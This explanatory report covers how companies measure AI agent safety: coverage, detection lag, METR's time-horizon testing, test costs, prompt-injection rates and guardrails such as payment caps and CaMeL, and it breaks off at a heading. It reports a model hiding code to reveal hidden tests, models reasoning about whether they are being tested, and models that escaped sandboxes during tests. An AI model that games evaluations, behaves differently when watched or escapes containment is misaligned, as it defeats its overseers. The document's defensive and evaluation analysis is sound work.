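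Unlisted agents make coverage look better than it is. If a company lists 100 agents and has checked the permissions of 80, it will report 80 percent coverage. If employees are running another 60 agents that nobody has listed or checked, the true figure is 50 percent. The company will keep reporting 80 percent unless it looks for these agents. When it finds them, its reported coverage will fall by 30 points even though its safeguards haven't deteriorated.

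Product documentation gives only a rough upper limit on some kinds of coverage. Staufer and colleagues found a documented way to pause or stop 20 of the 30 agents, and documented sandboxing, which confines an agent to an isolated environment, for nine. They found no documented guardrails for another nine. A company using one of these products may have switched its safety features off or added its own. The counts also don't account for how many customers each product has. If the nine sandboxed products ran most of the world's agents, sandboxing coverage could be far higher than 30 percent.

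Usage records are a closer measure of actual coverage than people's opinions. Anthropic estimated from such records that about 80 percent of tool calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard. But that figure is a share of calls rather than agents, and one safeguard of any kind is enough for an agent to qualify. An agent that needs approval to send emails can count as safeguarded even if it can delete a database on its own.

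### How long failures go unnoticed

A safeguard may be present on every agent and still catch problems late, which lets undetected errors accumulate. If errors occur at a steady rate, the number undiscovered at any one time equals that rate multiplied by the average time it takes to find an error. If staff took three months on average to find each error, the invoice agent that gets 48 invoices wrong each month would have about 144 undiscovered errors at any one time. If they took a week, it would have about 11, even if the agent were no more accurate.

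The average delay is hard to measure from incident reports because they include only failures that somebody has found. A payment error that stays hidden for two years is missing from this year's average. IT Brew reports that 70 percent of Kore.ai's respondents thought they lacked proper visibility into their agents and could not identify failures, so any incident count from such companies is a minimum.

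Better monitoring can make safety look worse. In the AvePoint survey, the share of organisations reporting at least one security breach related to generative AI rose from 75.1 to 89.5 percent in a year. More organisations may have suffered breaches, more may have noticed them, or both. Improved detection is a less likely explanation because the share that did not know whether employees were using unsanctioned AI tools rose from 6.3 to 17.6 percent over the same period. Neither figure shows how quickly organisations noticed breaches.

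A company can get a cleaner measurement by planting harmless errors and timing how long its staff take to find them. For instance, it could insert ten duplicate invoices into a test account and record when someone reports each one. Duplicates that nobody finds would count as failures instead of being left out of the average.

### Measures that would show the lag changing

The measure closest to the definition of a safety lag is the time between an agent getting a new power and the safeguards for that power passing a check. If on 1 March the company gave the invoice agent permission to pay suppliers, and the payment limits passed their test on 15 April, the lag was 45 days. If the limits passed in February, there was no lag. A company could calculate this from its permission logs and test records, and an industry body could publish the median across many companies.

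| Measure | Sign that the lag is narrowing | Data it needs | Does anyone collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Days between granting a power and checking its safeguards | The median falls to zero | Permission logs and dated test results | Companies may hold both; none of these surveys reports it |
| Coverage of agents that can move money or change important records | Coverage rises while the inventory also grows | A list of agents, their powers and the date of each check | No public figures across companies |
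| Unlisted agents | Searches of company systems turn up fewer | The inventory, compared with accounts and network activity | AvePoint's survey asks whether organisations know about such agents, not how many there are |
| Time taken to notice a failure | Staff find planted errors sooner and miss fewer | Times of planting and discovery | Some surveys ask for estimates; there is no public series from planted errors |
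| Safety information about a fixed set of products | Fewer than 135 of the 240 entries are blank | The same products and fields each year | Staufer and colleagues have a baseline, but the 2024 edition used different criteria |
| Days between an agent's release and an outside safety test | The delay falls and more products have a test | Release dates and dated test reports | Release dates are mostly public; the index documents outside tests for three of 30 agents |

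Each measure needs a definition that is fixed before the results come in. Otherwise, a company can raise its reported coverage by counting a signed policy as a check, and a developer can fill a blank entry with a page that contains no results.

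## Why does testing an agent take so long?

A careful evaluation of an AI agent takes at least a week or two once the tests exist, and writing the tests takes longer. The computation is quick, and most of the time goes to people inventing tasks, doing them by hand for comparison, and reading through what the agent did.

METR's measurements of time horizons show what takes time in testing an agent. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person needs for the tasks that the model completes at a given success rate, usually 50 percent. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the measure with 170 tasks. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon doesn't mean that the agent works for two hours. Time horizons measure capability rather than safety, but measuring how often an invoice agent obeys a forged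 instruction involves much the same steps.

### The steps of an evaluation

First, someone has to write the tasks. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check the results. Getting the tasks right takes a lot of work. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, it also removed 15 of the old tasks and revised another 53, together 40 percent of the original suite. The usual reasons were confusing instructions, faulty scoring, and shortcuts that let an agent pass without doing the work.

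The agent then needs an environment to work in. For METR this is a computer with files and tools, plus a scaffold, the software that passes the model's commands to the tools and returns the results. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that staff first try a new model on a small set of practice tasks to choose a suitable scaffold and fix failures unrelated to the model's ability. An invoice agent would need copies of the company's email, supplier file and accounts, and a pretend bank. Agents under test have sometimes reached outside systems, so testers have to seal the environment as well as make it realistic.

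METR also needs to know how long each task takes a person. It pays professionals, who have about five years of relevant experience on average, to attempt most of the tasks with roughly the same instructions and tools as the agent. METR then defines the task's length as the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. For three people, this is the cube root of the product of their times. One very slow person affects it less than they would affect an ordinary average.

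Next, METR runs the agent six times on each task, for about 1,000 runs in all. These could finish in about a day, but METR often has to restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs repair. A program scores the results. Language models, keyword searches and staff then flag runs in which the agent may have cheated, and several human reviewers check those runs before METR calculates a horizon. The process, from setting up the model to calculating the final figure, typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR already has the tasks and the times humans took to complete them, so this estimate doesn't include the time needed to produce them.

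The calculation is short. METR fits a curve in which the chance of success, p, falls as the human time for the task, t, rises:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a − b ln(t)

Here a and b are the values that best fit the agent's results. At 50 percent success the left side is zero, so the horizon is e^(a/b). At 80 percent the left side is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the horizon is shorter.

Few companies would accept a payment agent that succeeds 80 percent of the time, but METR does not publish a time horizon for a 99 percent success rate. To do so, it would need many more tasks, and very short ones, for which reliable human times are harder to get. Broken tasks would also matter much more. If faulty scoring makes 2 percent of the tasks impossible to pass, a perfect agent will score 98 percent, and the testers will wrongly conclude that it cannot reach 99.

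### Why long tasks are scarce

A test suite has to include tasks that the agent fails. Otherwise, testers know only that the agent's limit is beyond the hardest task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes this problem with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The model solved some of METR's hardest tasks, so METR's 12-hour estimate of its time horizon had a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours.

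Longer tasks, the obvious remedy, cost more to add because timing them takes more paid expert work. In the suite METR released in January, only 31 of the 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR had measured human times for five of those and used estimates for the rest. Three successful attempts at an eight-hour task take about 24 hours of expert work, so measuring all 31 would take at least 744 hours, plus the time spent on failed attempts. A month-long task would need three months of paid work before the agent started.

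METR can't create a long task by stringing short ones together. It treats 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many people could split the work between them. A long task is more like repairing a complex system in which each fix reveals another fault. Someone has to design such a task, check that it can be solved, and make sure no shortcut leads to the answer.

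To test how much the missing human times matter, ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data with code mostly written by AI. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals by 14 percent. Counting people's failed attempts, which METR leaves out, raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between one person and another would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time of the horizons, however, changed by less than 10 percent in every version. METR's data is therefore better evidence of agents' rapid improvement than of what a particular agent can do, which is mostly what a company needs to know when deciding whether to deploy one.

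Even along the steady trend, equal proportional increases in time horizon are not equally hard to achieve. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Among tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes, longer ones were hardly any harder for the systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

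METR's larger suite did not stay useful for long. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described it as nearly saturated, meaning that the strongest models could do almost all of its tasks. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its tracker. It listed a horizon of at least 16 hours and warned that measurements above that length were unreliable.

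On 20 November, 28 weeks after the May notice, METR published new results on AI research and development in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, as well as tasks that are more open-ended, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review article.

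Open-ended tasks are closer to real work, but they make human graders necessary again. In one of the new tasks, models designed AI evaluations, which METR's researchers then scored. A program can check in seconds whether code passes a test, but a researcher has to read a proposed evaluation and judge its quality.

### How scoring can change the answer

In June, METR (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model it had evaluated with its standard scaffold. METR counts a model as cheating when it exploits a fault in the test environment, or uses a method that the task forbids, instead of solving the task. In one case, the model hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted concealed source code that gave the expected answer.

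METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

| How METR treated the cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | Over 270 hours | Far beyond the suite's reliable range |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a scoring decision made after the runs had finished. Counting a run with cheating as a failure makes the model look too weak if it could have solved the task honestly. Counting it as a success gives the model credit for cheating. Leaving these runs out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that METR most needed.

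METR did not consider any of the three numbers robust. It concluded that the model was probably not far beyond the state of the art, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The evaluation still produced useful safety evidence, because reviewers learned how the model cheats, and a company could use that knowledge to decide what the model may access. METR adds that the wording of prompts and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate may differ in someone else's software.

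METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason extensively about the evaluation environment. If a model can tell a pretend bank from a real one, its good behaviour with the pretend bank is weaker evidence of how it would behave with a real one. METR worries that future models may show fewer signs of misbehaviour because they have learned to evade detection. It says a traditional test before release cannot rule this out, because testers would need deep access to the developer's internal systems.

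### Mistakes and leaks in the tests

The tests themselves contain errors, sometimes many. SWE-bench Verified is a widely used benchmark in which agents fix real software faults. In February 2026, OpenAI released an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, The Decoder reports in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 59.4 percent of them, or 82 problems, had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions. That means at least 16 percent of the benchmark's 500 problems are flawed. The audit also found that leading models had been trained on some of the problems. Flawed tests lower scores and leaked problems raise them, so a reader can't tell from a score alone whether it is too high or too low.

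Agents can also find answers during the test. In *The Evaluation Context Protocol (ECP)*, Wattamwar, Anandani and Kakirwar (2026) describe how an agent that has to fix a software fault might search the web, identify the project and copy the repair from its public history. The final code passes, and only the record of the agent's steps shows that the repair was copied. They also warn companies against spoiling their own tests. If engineers adjust the invoice agent's instructions every time it fails one of 200 test invoices, it will eventually pass all 200, but the company will know little about how it handles new ones.

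The usual remedy is to keep some test data secret, so that developers cannot train their models on it and a good result is less likely to come from memory. In July 2026, NIST launched a testbed that evaluates models on such data, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about the US government. Secrecy also makes errors in the tests harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified because it could read the problems, but only the people who run NIST's testbed can check its secret data for tests that reject correct answers. Because the testbed evaluates models, a company would still have to test the agent it builds on one.

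### Thirty thousand clean runs

Suppose the tasks are sound and nobody cheats. The number of runs then depends on how rare the failures have to be.

Many published scores make agents look more reliable than they are. Wattamwar and colleagues compare two ways to report three attempts at the same task. If each attempt succeeds 70 percent of the time, the agent has a 97.3 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.3³) but only a 34.3 percent chance of succeeding all three times (0.7³). A programmer who can pick the best of three drafts may reasonably care about the first number, but a company whose agent pays invoices cares about the second.

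If an agent completes n independent runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95 percent confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. This is because, if p is the chance that the agent fails on any one run, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This drops to 5 percent when np equals ln 20, or about 3. At this confidence level, a hundred clean runs show that the failure rate is below about 3 percent. Showing that it is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

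If each run takes eight hours and the tester has 100 copies of the environment running in parallel, 30,000 runs take 2,400 hours, or 100 days. Epoch AI (2026), a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the top model has changed about every seven weeks. At that rate, it would change twice before the test ended. METR has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its tracker has listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as recent models for which it had no time horizon estimate.

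Most business tasks are much shorter than eight hours. If the invoice agent takes five minutes per invoice, 100 environments can get through 30,000 invoices in 25 hours. At 500 invoices a month, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean one bad payment every 20 months, which many companies would accept. But the rule assumes 30,000 independent runs, and running 100 invoices 300 times each doesn't provide them, because an agent often gets the same result each time it repeats a task. In METR's tests on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If the invoice agent always misreads one unusual layout, testing it repeatedly on other layouts will never reveal the problem. The company needs thousands of different invoices, including forgeries, and someone has to create them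 and record the right answers.

Thirty thousand runs is also an optimistic figure, because it allows no failures. An agent that fails on average once in 20,000 runs fails half as often as the target allows, yet it has only a 22 percent chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. To have a 95 percent chance, it would have to fail no more than about once in 585,000 runs. If the tester plans to allow one failure, the test needs about 47,000 runs. And if engineers change the agent in response to a failure, the earlier successful runs no longer count in full, because they came from a different agent.

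More parallel environments shorten the wait. With 1,000 of them, testing takes 10 days instead of 100. The bill stays about the same because the number of runs doesn't change. At an assumed $20 per eight-hour run, 30,000 runs cost $600,000. Real prices vary a lot, but long-running agents can be expensive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October the median researcher at the company used $2,400 of agent computing a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth used at least $23,000.

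Parallel runs also make grading harder, because all the transcripts arrive at once. If a reviewer spends ten minutes on each, 30,000 transcripts take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of one person's work. Testers therefore use programs to check whatever has a definite answer, such as the account number on a payment, and a second AI system to grade the rest. Wattamwar and colleagues recommend checking such a grader against at least 100 human-labelled examples before trusting it. When failures are rare, these examples need to be selected carefully, because a random hundred would probably contain no failures and so couldn't show whether the grader can detect one.

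Running more tests in parallel can't show how often an agent will fail against an attacker who adapts. The 3/n rule applies only when future cases resemble the tested ones. Someone forging invoices can rewrite a hidden instruction that fails and keep trying until one works. After 30,000 clean runs against known tricks, a new trick could still have a success rate of 50 percent. Testers can hire people to invent attacks, but the result depends on how skilled those people are and how long they try, and no simple formula accounts for either.

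### Why testing the model does not test the agent

A model developer could spread the cost of 30,000 runs over thousands of customers, but each customer could rely on the results only in part, because a deployed agent combines the model with one company's tools, permissions and data.

The surrounding software affects results even when the model and tasks stay the same. In January METR moved from its own evaluation software to Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, and compared five models on the same tasks in both. GPT-4o and o3, two older OpenAI models, did significantly better in the old software. GPT-4o's estimated horizon was 9.2 minutes in the old software and 6.0 in Inspect, and METR suspects that the scaffold and its prompts caused the difference. The difference was small for most of the models, but METR was trying to keep everything else equal, and two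 companies setting up invoice agents would not.

The kind of work matters more. OpenAI estimated that on internal research tasks, its agents succeeded without help 79 percent of the time when monitoring training runs, 35 percent when launching them, and 25 percent when writing code that serves models to users. A single score for "AI research" would mislead a manager about all of these jobs.

Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what agents can do at work. He estimates that the tasks agents complete 80 percent of the time are about nine minutes long inside Google and about 16 minutes long inside OpenAI, after his own adjustment to the OpenAI figure for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. His projections from benchmark scores are 41 and 33 times as long. Two problems with this comparison explain part of the gap, but not all of it. METR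 times people who are new to a project, while staff who know it can be up to ten times as fast, so the same work counts as a shorter task inside a company. The projections are also extrapolated from a general index of capability, because METR had no reliable measurements for tasks that long.

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, goes further and argues that we can learn almost nothing from the benchmark about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers. He objects that the tasks are artificial and that METR takes its human completion times from a small, unrepresentative group. METR itself lists many of the differences he mentions between its tasks and real work. None of the tasks in its original suite involved interacting with another agent, and very few had penalties for mistakes. But an invoice agent may well negotiate with a supplier's agent, and a wrong payment is costly even if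 the agent notices it a minute later. Witkin's conclusion seems too strong, since a model that cannot do well-defined tasks is unlikely to do messy ones. For a company planning to deploy an agent, though, good benchmark results mainly justify starting its own tests.

Tests of an agent have to cover how it gets to its result. An agent could open the salary file for no reason and then pay the right supplier the right amount, and a test that checks only payments would pass it. Benchmarks for this wider kind of testing are still immature, at least in heavy industry. *Autonomous intelligence for mining productivity* (Guerin, Dehoux and Nakhla, 2026) reports finding no evaluation framework that covers response time, health and safety, auditability and cost per decision together. Its authors propose their own framework, so they have some interest in finding a gap. An existing framework might also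 handle safety well while ignoring cost. Two of the three authors work for the mining company Eramet, and the paper treats such measurements as conditions for deployment.

### What to test again after a change

A model update can alter an agent overnight even if the company changes nothing else. The new model may read difficult invoices better and also follow planted instructions more readily, or stop asking the clerk about cases that the old model found doubtful. An improved average score does not rule out any of this. How much the company has to retest depends on what changed:

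| Change to the invoice agent | What the company should test again |
|---|---|
| New model version | Everything that depends on the model's judgement: odd invoices, planted instructions, use of each tool, and when it asks a clerk |
| New tool, such as a currency converter | Tasks that use the tool, and harmful combinations with the tools it already has |
| Wider permissions, such as adding suppliers | The errors and forgeries that the new permission makes costly |
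| New data, such as invoices in Portuguese | Ordinary and forged examples of the new kind |

A payment limit enforced by a separate program does not depend on the model's judgement. After a model update, the company only needs to confirm that every payment still passes through that program and that the program still blocks excessive ones, which takes minutes. The more a company relies on such limits rather than on the model's judgement, the less testing it has to repeat after each update.

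For the rest, the company can keep a set of withheld invoices and run the old and new models on them side by side. It still needs fresh cases, because the set gradually stops being an independent test if engineers consult it after every update. The company also has to know when an update has happened. If the platform can replace the model without telling its customers, they may rely on old test results that no longer apply to the agent they are using.

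### How much evidence a low-risk agent needs

Most agents don't need 30,000 test runs. Suppose an agent drafts meeting summaries, the participants read them, and a bad summary wastes ten minutes of someone's time. The company might tolerate a failure rate of 5 percent, and about 60 runs without a failure would show that the agent meets that limit. One employee could check those in a day or two. Requiring the same evidence as for a payment agent would waste money and probably lead staff to use unapproved tools instead. Very few of the agent actions in Anthropic's sample looked irreversible, so smaller tests like this would be enough for a large part of current use.

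How long testing takes depends on what the agent can access as well as what it is for. An agent that writes excellent summaries could still leak a contract if it can read all the company's email and send messages to outsiders. Finding no errors in sixty summaries would not show whether the agent leaks information. The company could test for leaks at length, or it could remove the agent's ability to send messages, which takes less work.

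The same reasoning can reduce the testing needed for riskier agents. If a reliable limit stops the invoice agent from paying more than $1,000 at a time, and one in every 1,000 payments is bad, then bad payments on 500 invoices a month would cost the company at most $500 a month on average. Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean runs, a tenth of the earlier number. That many runs is enough only if the limit holds when someone is trying to get past it.

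## How well do guardrails hold?

Whether a payment limit holds against an attacker depends mostly on what enforces it. A company can rely on the model to refuse a bad payment, on other software to block it, or on a clerk to notice it. Nearly all the failure rates that AI developers publish are for the model, which is the hardest of the three to make dependable.

### Model, software and clerk

Model-level guardrails start with training. A developer shows the model many planted instructions and rewards it for carrying on with its real task. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes GPT-Red, an automated attacker the company uses for this training. Developers can also add filters around the model. One filter might scan each invoice for text addressed to an AI system, and another might check the payment the agent proposes. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards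 for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic added a filter of the second kind to Claude Opus 5.5 in September, a classifier that screens a coding agent's actions before they run. Training and filters both depend on learned judgement, so they make a forged invoice less likely to succeed but can't guarantee that it will fail.

System-level guardrails are ordinary software that limits what the agent can do, whatever the model decides. A sandbox might let the invoice agent open only one folder and connect only to the bank. Another guardrail is to split the agent into a part that reads invoices and a part that pays them. The payment service's check against the supplier file is a fixed rule on actions. *AGENTSAFE* (Khan, Joyce and Habiba, 2025), a framework by three IBM employees, proposes writing such rules as code, linking each one to a listed risk, and logging every version so that an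 auditor can trace which rule allowed an action.

When payments require human approval, the payment service holds each one until a clerk releases it. The clerk may know things the rules don't cover, such as that a supplier closed last month. But the clerk needs time to check the payment and needs to see the invoice itself. If the approval screen shows only the agent's summary, a hijacked agent can write one that makes a fraudulent payment look legitimate.

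### Why a model obeys an invoice

A language model receives the company's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the contents of the invoice as one sequence of text, and it works out its next step from the whole sequence. Developers can mark where the invoice begins and train the model to give marked text less authority. But the invoice still influences the output, as it must for the agent to read the amount.

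Databases once had a similar weakness. A customer could type a command into the box for a name, and the database would run it. Programmers largely fixed this by sending commands and data separately, but current language models don't separate the two. According to the blog SuperAlign, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre has warned that prompt injection may never be fully solved in the model for this reason. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* notes that OpenAI made a similar admission in December 2025.

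Telling the agent to ignore every instruction in an invoice wouldn't work either, because honest invoices contain many that it should follow, such as "quote reference 4471 with your payment" and "deduct 2 percent if you pay within ten days". It should not follow "pay into our new account" without a check, even though that is also an ordinary sentence from a supplier. To tell these instructions apart, the agent needs information about what each would lead to, and perhaps about who really wrote it.

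### The newest attack rates

Much of the current evidence comes from Gray Swan, a security firm that runs arenas in which AI agents face hijacking attempts. It turns attacks from these arenas into a benchmark for indirect prompt injection, such as instructions hidden in a forged invoice. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on 1,810 curated attacks from the early 2026 arenas. The attacks covered coding, tool use and computer use, and sought to cause harms such as data theft and unauthorised payments. With safeguards on, the estimated chance of at least one success in 15 attempts was 8.5 percent, down from 27.0 percent for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

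Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reports results similar to or better than those of Opus 5 on every prompt injection evaluation it includes, so the Opus 5 figures are a reasonable guide to the newer model on these tests. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes Opus 5's July system card, which gives attack success rates of 0.2 percent on one attempt and 2.0 percent within 15. The best model from another company, Meta's Muse Spark, had a rate of 16.5 percent within 15 attempts. The Opus 5.5 card also warns that the new model is more likely than earlier ones to follow some malicious instructions.

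Anthropic's 2.0 percent for Opus 5 and OpenAI's 8.5 percent for Astra aren't directly comparable. The two companies' tests evidently differ, since GPT-5.6 Sol's rate is 20.0 percent in Anthropic's card and 27.0 percent in OpenAI's. Opus 5's rate is a tenth of Sol's on Anthropic's test, while Astra's is just under a third of Sol's on OpenAI's. This suggests that Opus 5 is more robust than Astra, but doesn't show by how much.

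The success rate of attacks also depends on how the agent interacts with other software. Opus 4.6, released in February, resisted all 200 hijacking attempts in a constrained coding environment. When the same model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8 percent of the time, VentureBeat reported from the model's system card. An invoice agent that clicks through accounting software may be much easier to hijack than one that can only call a payment function.

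| Model | Conditions | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Gray Swan attacks, safeguards on, 15 attempts | 8.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks, 1 attempt | 0.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Gray Swan attacks, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's own automated indirect attacks, average per query | 0.21% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Browser agent in Anthropic's software, 129 scenarios | 0% |
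| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards off | 31.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Browser agent, per attempt, safeguards on | 0.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Agent operating a screen, 200 attempts, safeguards on | 57.1% |

In the Opus 4.8 figures from VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*, safeguards added around the model cut the hijacking rate by a factor of about 60. A company that builds its own invoice agent on the same model may not get those safeguards, since Anthropic measured them in its own products. The zero for Opus 5 is encouraging, but by the 3/n rule, no successful hijackings in 129 independent scenarios would show only that the rate is below about 2.3 percent.

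OpenAI's 0.21 percent needs a different caution, because the test used an automated attacker from the same family as the one OpenAI trains against. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* adds that such percentages are the share of attempts that succeed in a test, not the probability of a breach in use. Real emails contain far fewer attacks than a benchmark does, but a determined forger may write better ones.

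Attacks designed for a particular agent can succeed far more often than existing ones. In January 2025, NIST's testing centre tried to hijack an agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a set of simulated office tasks. The strongest attack already known succeeded 11 percent of the time. After the centre's red team devised new attacks for the same agent, the strongest succeeded 81 percent of the time. Models have improved enormously since then, so the 81 percent figure is little guide to how Astra or Opus 5.5 would perform. But a low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is still weak evidence that an agent will resist new ones.

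### One percent, a hundred times

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each forged invoice has a 1 percent chance of hijacking an agent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Reducing the chance per invoice to 0.1 percent lowers the total to about 10 percent, but sending 1,000 invoices, which costs almost nothing, raises it back to about 63 percent. The forger can also target many companies. At the 0.2 percent success rate that Anthropic measured for a single attempt, sending one forged invoice to each of 1,000 companies would hijack two agents on average.

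Measured attack success rates rise more slowly with repeated attempts than the formula predicts. For Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, Gray Swan found success rates of 4.7 percent for one attempt, 33.6 percent for ten and 63 percent for 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With a 4.7 percent success rate per attempt, the formula gives about 38 percent for ten attempts and 99 percent for 100.

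A likely reason is that some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose an attack works 10 percent of the time on a tenth of a company's invoice types and never on the rest. The average success rate is 1 percent. After 100 attempts at each type, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded on the vulnerable tenth and none of the others, so the overall rate is about 10 percent instead of the 63 percent the formula gives. The formula therefore tends to overstate the danger from a fixed set of attacks. It can understate the danger if the attacker learns from each failure, because p then rises with each attempt.

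### Making a successful attack cheap

Suppose an agent receives 100 forged invoices, each with a 1 percent chance of redirecting a $200,000 payment. The expected loss is 100 × 0.01 × $200,000, or $200,000. Training that halves the chance of success would halve the loss to $100,000. If the payment service instead caps each payment at $1,000, the expected loss falls to $1,000 with the same model. To get that result from training alone, the developer would have to reduce the chance of success by a factor of 200, to 0.005 percent.

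The company can also check the cap, whereas nobody knows p for an attack that doesn't exist yet. If a new trick succeeds every time, 100 forged invoices will cost at most $100,000 under the payment cap, or at most $5,000 a day with a daily limit of that amount. The supplier-file check would reduce the loss further.

Limiting how much an agent can do does little to contain some losses. An agent that emails a confidential contract to a stranger does all the damage in one message, so even a limit of one email a day would hardly help. The company has to keep the data from the agent or block the channel instead, for example by letting an invoice agent email only addresses in the supplier file.

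Fixed limits can fail too, especially when the software that enforces them has a flaw. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes Claude models that reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The same post cites OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped an isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. These were tests of hacking ability, so an invoice agent is much less likely to do the same. But a sandbox that holds an ordinary agent today may fail if the agent runs on a model that can find new flaws by itself.

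### Fixing the plan before reading the invoice

Payment limits suit an agent with a narrow job. An assistant that reads email, edits documents and books travel needs many more permissions, which its owner can't easily list in advance. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) describes CaMeL, a more general defence designed at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich.

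CaMeL divides the work between two models. For the invoice agent, one model would see the clerk's request but not the invoice. It would write a short program to extract the supplier, amount and account from the invoice, find the purchase order, and pay if the two match. The other model would read the invoice and fill in those fields, but couldn't call any tools. A separate interpreter would run the program and record where each value came from. Before paying, it would check the payment against a policy, for example that the account number must come from the supplier file and not from the invoice.

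Planted text can't add a step, because the program exists before anything reads the invoice. It also can't send a value anywhere the policy forbids. These guarantees hold even if the model reading the invoice is completely fooled, as long as the interpreter and policies are correct. But CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values are right. A forged invoice could still make the model report $900 instead of $700, and only the comparison with the purchase order would catch the error.

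CaMeL's security guarantees make agents somewhat less useful. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks with its guarantees in force, while an undefended agent completed 84 percent. It works least well when the plan has to depend on what the agent reads, as when a manager asks it to "do whatever the client's email asks". It should work better on invoices, which involve nearly the same steps every time, than on the average AgentDojo task. Someone still has to write the policies for each tool and keep them up to date.

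Google's researchers released CaMeL's code as a research artefact rather than a product. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*, Microsoft has developed a related approach, FIDES, which also tracks where information comes from and uses fixed checks to prevent indirect injection. There is little evidence that companies routinely run either design. A company can copy the central idea without waiting for a product, by having one component enter invoice details into a fixed form and another pay using only that form.

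### How much can a person review?

Software teams provide the best evidence on how human approval holds up under a heavier load, because they have long required a colleague to review each proposed change, called a pull request, before merging it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) studied 802 developers and found that AI use was associated with 2.09 times as many pull requests. The share that reviewers merged stayed flat, as did the share that the team later reverted.

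Review did not visibly collapse when the work doubled, which seems encouraging for human approval. But at the same rates, twice the volume means twice as many bad changes. A team that previously merged 100 changes and reverted two would now merge 209 and revert about four. Reverts also happen only when someone notices a fault, so the revert rate would look the same if hurried reviewers let through more subtle errors that nobody has found yet.

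The invoice clerk faces the same pressure. Checking 500 invoices a month at two minutes each takes about 17 hours. If the agent does well and the company therefore gives it 5,000 a month, checking takes 167 hours, roughly a full-time job of approving payments that are almost always fine. People given such a job tend to stop looking, much as experienced Claude Code users turn off approvals more often than new ones do.

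Approval works better when agents rarely need it. If the payment service sends the clerk only new bank accounts, unusual amounts and first-time suppliers, and these make up 5 percent of 500 monthly invoices, the clerk has 25 to examine and can phone the supplier about each one. Khan and colleagues propose recording how often an agent escalates an action and how often people overrule it. If a clerk has approved 2,000 payments in a row, the agent may be excellent or the clerk may have stopped reading. The company could find out which by planting a few forged invoices and checking whether the clerk catches them.

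### Agents that break rules with no attacker

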